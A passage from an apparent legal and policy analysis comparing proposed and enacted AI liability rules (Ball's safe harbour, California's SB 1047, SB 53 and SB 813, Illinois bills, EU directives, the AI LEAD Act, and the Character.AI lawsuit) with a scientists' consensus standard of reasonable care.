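Ball's other main argument compares misuse of AI to telephone fraud, whose victims cannot sue the telephone company. He expects AI to become a similar foundation for the rest of the economy. He adds that intelligence underlies everything people do, so it is hard to say what misuse a developer could not foresee. However, the scientists' standard also requires that the harm be preventable. The comparison with telephones is also imperfect, because the developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse dangerous requests. Ball acknowledges that many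 industries with this kind of immunity are among the most heavily regulated in America.

Even so, he doesn't want a single government regulator for frontier AI. He expects doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies to lobby it for rules that protect them from AI. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly, and gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The bureau did not get the money it needed, even though the controls often had support from both parties. These are serious problems for any licensing agency, including one for the exceptionally capable systems the scientists had in mind.

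Ball proposes private oversight instead. A legislature would create a commission to license several private bodies, which would write safety standards and compete for developers. A developer that chose to join one would have an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over other people's misuse of its models unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, so this protection would not have covered OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face.

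Competition could encourage developers to join the most lenient body. The commission could discourage this by revoking a negligent body's licence, which would remove protection from every developer the body had certified. But the commission might hesitate to punish careful companies along with a careless one, especially if two or three of the leading developers had joined the same body.

A larger difficulty is that immunity removes the incentive liability provides. Suppose a certified developer learns, a month after its audit, that a new trick gets past its safeguards, and that a $3 million repair would avert $20 million in expected harm to outsiders. The developer would normally have good reason to pay for the repair, but under the safe harbour it has that reason only if leaving the flaw alone might count as gross negligence or lead to the loss of its certificate. Victims of ordinary carelessness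 would also go without compensation unless the criminal could pay or the legislature set up a fund like the one for vaccine injuries.

Ball's earlier idea in Hyperdimensional has a similar weakness. He suggested that AI systems could negotiate contracts to divide the risk between developers and their business customers, in exchange for a shield against tort claims. A reader replied that the main question is what a careless developer owes an injured outsider who has no contract with it. Ball had allowed for contracts that would compensate outsiders, but outsiders would have no part in negotiating them.

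Ball would consider a weaker safe harbour that might cover only incidents below a certain number of deaths or $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the protection could end, or courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. This would preserve some claims after a disaster but remove liability for losses that a large developer can pay, which is where Shavell's tests suggest liability works best.

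The immunity is necessary mainly because Ball's scheme is voluntary. One of his chief inspirations was the paper on regulatory markets by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies could choose among private regulators but would have to choose one. A government that made membership compulsory would not need to offer immunity in return, so it could combine private audits with ordinary liability. Developers could then no longer stay out if they thought the courts would treat them better, an option Ball sees as an advantage of a voluntary scheme.

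## How far laws and court rulings adopted the scientists' standard

California already had a law close to the scientists' standard when they published the consensus paper. Section 1714 of the state's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and it does not exempt AI developers. American frontier AI laws passed since 2023 require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. They mostly do not make the duty of care more definite, make it easier to enforce, or protect developers from it, so existing law still determines liability for harm.

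### A duty of reasonable care in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came much closer to what the scientists wanted. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

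The bill required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, but it did not make foreseeability a separate condition for liability. To decide whether a developer had been careful, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer that did as much as its competitors could still have lost if the whole industry was careless.

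SB 1047 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks a release can be negligent even when nobody knows how to make the model safer, and Gabriel Weil disagrees. For the models it covered, the bill would have settled the question in Ramakrishnan's favour, because releasing a model that posed such a risk would have broken the law.

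The scientists had not said whether developers should pay fines or compensation. SB 1047 provided for both, but only California's Attorney General could have sued under it. The civil penalty would have been at most 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a later violation, and the money would have gone into a state law enforcement fund. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the first penalty could have been up to $20 million.

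The Attorney General could also have claimed monetary damages, which had no such limit, though the bill did not specify how the money would reach victims. Punitive damages would still have required malice, oppression or fraud, as they ordinarily do in California. The bill therefore did not adopt Weil's proposal to punish developers for disasters that nearly happened.

SB 1047 would have preserved injured people's existing right to sue for negligence and made some of those cases easier to prove. Developers would have had to keep test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to take reasonable care to ensure that a model's actions could be traced to it. Traceability would help victims of a cyberattack who suspect that an AI agent was involved but cannot tell whose.

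Two other clauses would have made it harder for developers to avoid paying. One would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto its customers. The other would have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability unreasonably, for example by putting the riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money.

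### Which of the scientists supported it

Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who co-wrote the consensus paper, publicly supported SB 1047. On 7 August 2024, they and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders about the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called it "the bare minimum". They wrote that it had no licensing regime and "doesn't even hold companies strictly liable" for a catastrophe.

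This letter is better evidence of the scientists' views on strict liability than anything in the consensus paper. They understood that strict liability was a stronger measure than the bill's, but they mentioned its absence to show how little SB 1047 demanded and did not ask the legislature to add it. A week later, in an essay for Fortune, Bengio (2024) again called the bill a bare minimum, this time against "foreseeable risks".

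Their support does not show that the paper led to the bill. SB 1047 uses the standard of reasonable care, which is common to all negligence law, and its drafters could have found it there.

### The August amendments

An earlier draft of SB 1047 set a stricter standard than reasonable care, requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, changed this to "reasonable care" two weeks before the final votes. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, explains that he did so partly because models behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill.

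The change brought SB 1047 closer to the consensus paper's proposal to exclude harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. But Calvin says the amendments came out of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, and he describes reasonable care as the most common standard in existing tort law.

Other amendments weakened enforcement. Wiener removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and gave some of its work to an existing one. He also limited civil penalties to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent risk. According to a critical article in Tech Policy Press, the Attorney General could now sue a careless developer only after its model had done harm.

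Under the bill's final text, the Attorney General could still have sought a penalty for an imminent threat to public safety, or asked a court to order a developer to comply. But a developer that skipped its safety tests would have paid no penalty if no harm or imminent threat resulted. In that respect, the amended bill would have worked more like liability than a system of inspections.

SB 1047 would have let a public enforcer, the Attorney General, bring a case over the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill's duty of care began before training, so it would have covered a model still in testing. The Attorney General would have had to show that poor containment created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the break-in alone would not prove. But an imminent threat to the public would have been enough for a penalty, so the case would not have depended on whether tort law compensates Hugging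 Face for the cost of an investigation.

### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large model.

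The governor did not list liability among his reasons. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors" should be clear and enforceable, and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His message is not evidence that he rejected a duty of reasonable care, though he may have had reasons he did not publish.

His main objection does apply to the scope of the consensus paper, which also proposed holding only the developers and owners of frontier models accountable. A careless company with a small model trained on virology data would have fallen outside both proposals, although ordinary negligence law would still apply to it.

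### Disclosure instead of a duty to pay

Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025, and it became law that September. It imposes no general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

| Law | Main duties of large frontier developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it; report serious incidents | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
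| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025, in force from January 2027) | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Publish a plan and follow it; hire an independent auditor every year | State officials can see the full audit reports |

JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes the Illinois law as making companies accountable. This is true in the limited sense that companies must explain their safety practices to the public and the state, but it falls short of the accountability "for harms" that the scientists wanted.

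The difference affects how much a developer stands to lose. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026) says that penalties under SB 53 depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million. Suppose a developer promises in its published plan to install a $20 million safeguard and then decides not to. If the state treated this as a single violation and nothing else followed, the company would still save $19 million after paying the maximum fine. That maximum would be the same whether the missing safeguard led to no damage or to $10 billion of it. SB 1047 would have allowed a $20 million fine for a model that took $200 million of computing to train, plus damages.

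SB 53 partly reflects another of the scientists' ideas. In 2024 they wanted governments to hold developers liable for safety claims that turned out to be false, and SB 53 penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that tested its model carefully and reached the wrong answer would not be penalised, though it might be liable under the scientists' wording.

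SB 53 and the RAISE Act give people injured by a model no new right to sue for compensation. SB 53 allows private lawsuits only by employees whose company punishes them for reporting dangers. An injured bystander would have to sue under ordinary tort law, where the developer's published plan might serve as evidence of what the developer knew and considered reasonable.

Audits could provide better evidence than the plans do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their auditors must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. If an auditor reported that a developer had stopped monitoring for misuse, and criminals later used its model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would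 want the report as evidence. The law requires the developer to publish only a summary, so the lawyers would probably need a court order to see the full report.

An earlier version of SB 53 had also required annual audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement, and several other California bills lost similar ones. Business groups had objected that AI auditors had no agreed standards or professional body, and the committee thought this was the main obstacle. This led to a California bill about AI auditors.

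### The safe harbour that California dropped

Senator Jerry McNerney's original version of SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if a private body certified their models. Lawmakers weakened this protection in stages.

| Date | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Give the developer a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
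| May 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise |
| January 2026 | Nothing specified |
| September 2026, as signed | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |

The first version conflicted with the consensus paper's standard. A certified developer that carelessly left a known weakness in its safeguards would have owed nothing for personal injury or property damage, though the harm was foreseeable and easy to prevent. Even a reckless developer would have had a defence. Dean Ball's proposed safe harbour is less generous because it would not protect reckless or grossly negligent developers.

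Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the consensus paper, nevertheless supported the bill at that stage. They signed an open letter published by Fathom (2025), the organisation that sponsored SB 813. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also signed, ten months after the institute had recommended strict liability to the US Senate. The 21 signatories praised the bill's independent safety standards and listed "certain legal protections" among the benefits for developers that joined.

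The letter's signatories did not discuss what injured people would lose. They also acknowledged that they might disagree about AI policy in general, so the letter doesn't show the four scientists had given up on liability. It does suggest they were willing to accept less liability in return for outside scrutiny. Hadfield had long argued for private regulators.

In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee was more sceptical, arguing that immunity makes people less careful and leaves the injured to bear losses that are not their fault. It also pointed out that certifying bodies would audit their own independence, and that Fathom hoped to become one of them.

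The bill's main safeguard would have let the Attorney General withdraw a certifying body's authority if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The people whose injuries led to the withdrawal would still have lost their cases, because the developer's defence depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened.

In May 2025, SB 813 offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Even this would have mattered in a close case, because a victim without access to the company's records might have been unable to rebut it.

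By January 2026, the provisions summarised in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included any protection from lawsuits. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the scheme now lacked "clear incentives". The objection was reasonable, since developers have less reason to volunteer for an expensive audit if they get no legal protection in return, but a good audit could still impress customers, insurers or a jury.

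Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the enacted text, has no safe harbour. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard set under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the jury a favourable audit, and an injured person can point to a danger that the auditor missed. Courts usually treat regulatory compliance in much the same way.

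Under SB 813, failing to meet one of the law's standards also does not in itself make a developer liable, and no developer has to hire an auditor. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for auditors, so the law may have little effect on lawsuits before then. Senator McNerney's office traces the idea to a recommendation from the governor's expert panel on AI. That account is better evidence of where the law came from than four scientists' support for an earlier version.

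### Illinois's proposed shield

In February 2026, while California was removing its safe harbour, Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would create one for the worst disasters. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. It would also have to publish its safety protocol and a transparency report.

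The bill would remove the scientists' standard in the cases where the most people are hurt. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to notice a weakness in its safeguards. If a criminal exploits the weakness and kills one person, the family could sue for negligence. If he causes mass casualties that count as critical harm, the developer would owe the families nothing unless they proved it was at least reckless, meaning it consciously ignored a serious risk.

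Ball has considered the opposite kind of safe harbour, which would protect developers only when the harm is below a certain amount. Liability deters least when losses are very large. That might justify replacing it with strong regulation, such as licensing, but publishing documents is a much weaker substitute.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026. A company spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Fortune, 2026). Weil told Fortune that the bill gave "near total protection from liability" in exchange for "a very weak requirement." His objection is to be expected because he advocates strict liability, but it also follows from the scientists' more modest standard.

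PPC Land (2026) called OpenAI's support for SB 3444 a notable shift, since the company had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. The bill was still in a Senate committee at the time, with a deadline of 24 April. Illinois later enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported and which emphasizes audits instead of immunity.

### The two European directives

The European Union considered one directive based on fault and another based on defective products. It adopted only the second.

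In September 2022, a year before the consensus paper, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to prove fault under their own country's law, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. These rules would have made it easier for victims to use a standard like the scientists'. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it.

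The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It goes beyond the scientists' standard, since a developer that took reasonable care can still be liable for a defect.

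It also keeps part of the foreseeability condition. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If a voice assistant triggered seizures through an effect that no scientist could have detected, its developer could use this defence. The defence would not apply if a better test would have revealed the danger, even if no company had yet thought to run that test. Countries may restrict the defence for some products.

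Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the developer refuses to hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of loss, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A patient injured by a faulty AI medical assistant could claim, but a company whose business records were deleted by an AI agent could not. The company would have to rely on its contract or on national fault rules, without the help the withdrawn directive would have provided.

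The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A university group that posts a small model for anyone to use would normally be exempt. A frontier developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services might not be, and courts will have to decide where commercial activity begins. If a business builds an exempt model into a product it sells, an injured customer can claim compensation from that business.

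In the outbreak caused by a modified vaccine model, the original developer's liability would depend largely on why it had published the weights, and also on whether the model was defective when it left the developer's control. The exemption therefore does not protect every company that gives a model away, but the consensus paper has no exception for free models.

### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bring American law closer to Europe's. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. States could still give people stronger protection.

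The bill would settle whether software is a product, a question on which many claims now depend. The consensus paper concentrates on frontier models, but the bill would let people sue over harm from a small company's companion chatbot, such as harm to a teenager, as well as over a defect in a leading model. Claimants would still need to show something wrong with the product or its warnings, so the bill stops well short of the strict liability for catastrophes that the Future of Life Institute recommends.

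The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would rely on audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license private auditors to check large frontier developers twice a year, and the centre could refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement. This is closer to the regulation the scientists wanted than to the liability they asked for, because it aims to find dangerous practices before anyone is hurt.

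Congress could also override state statutes and the tort law that judges have made. SB 1047 included a provision that it would not apply where federal law displaced it. A federal statute that replaced state safety laws but preserved tort claims would leave negligence law in place. If it removed both, people hurt by a careless developer could have less protection than they had before the scientists wrote their paper.

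### Chatbot cases and the meaning of "product"

Courts have begun to apply existing law to AI companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on a chatbot and that the company had failed to protect children.

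In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the chatbot's messages. This distinction may be hard to apply in other cases. If a model tells a user how to make a poison, the user's victims could complain about a missing safeguard, while the developer could reply that they were really objecting to the model's words.

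Conway also let the negligence claim proceed, reasoning that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public. The scientists had used the same kind of reasoning, but Conway drew on Florida tort law, not their paper.

The ruling is limited as a precedent. Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, and she did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it had caused the boy's death. Her interpretation of Florida law does not bind Florida courts. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court will answer those questions in this case.

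The case also offers little guidance on harm to people who don't use the product. Garcia's son used the app, and the company had chosen how to present it to him. If a criminal used an AI model to damage a power station, the station's owner would have a harder case against the developer, because the criminal's decision would come between the developer and the harm. A court could accept that a chatbot app is a product and still reject the owner's claim because it found no defect or no sufficient causal link.
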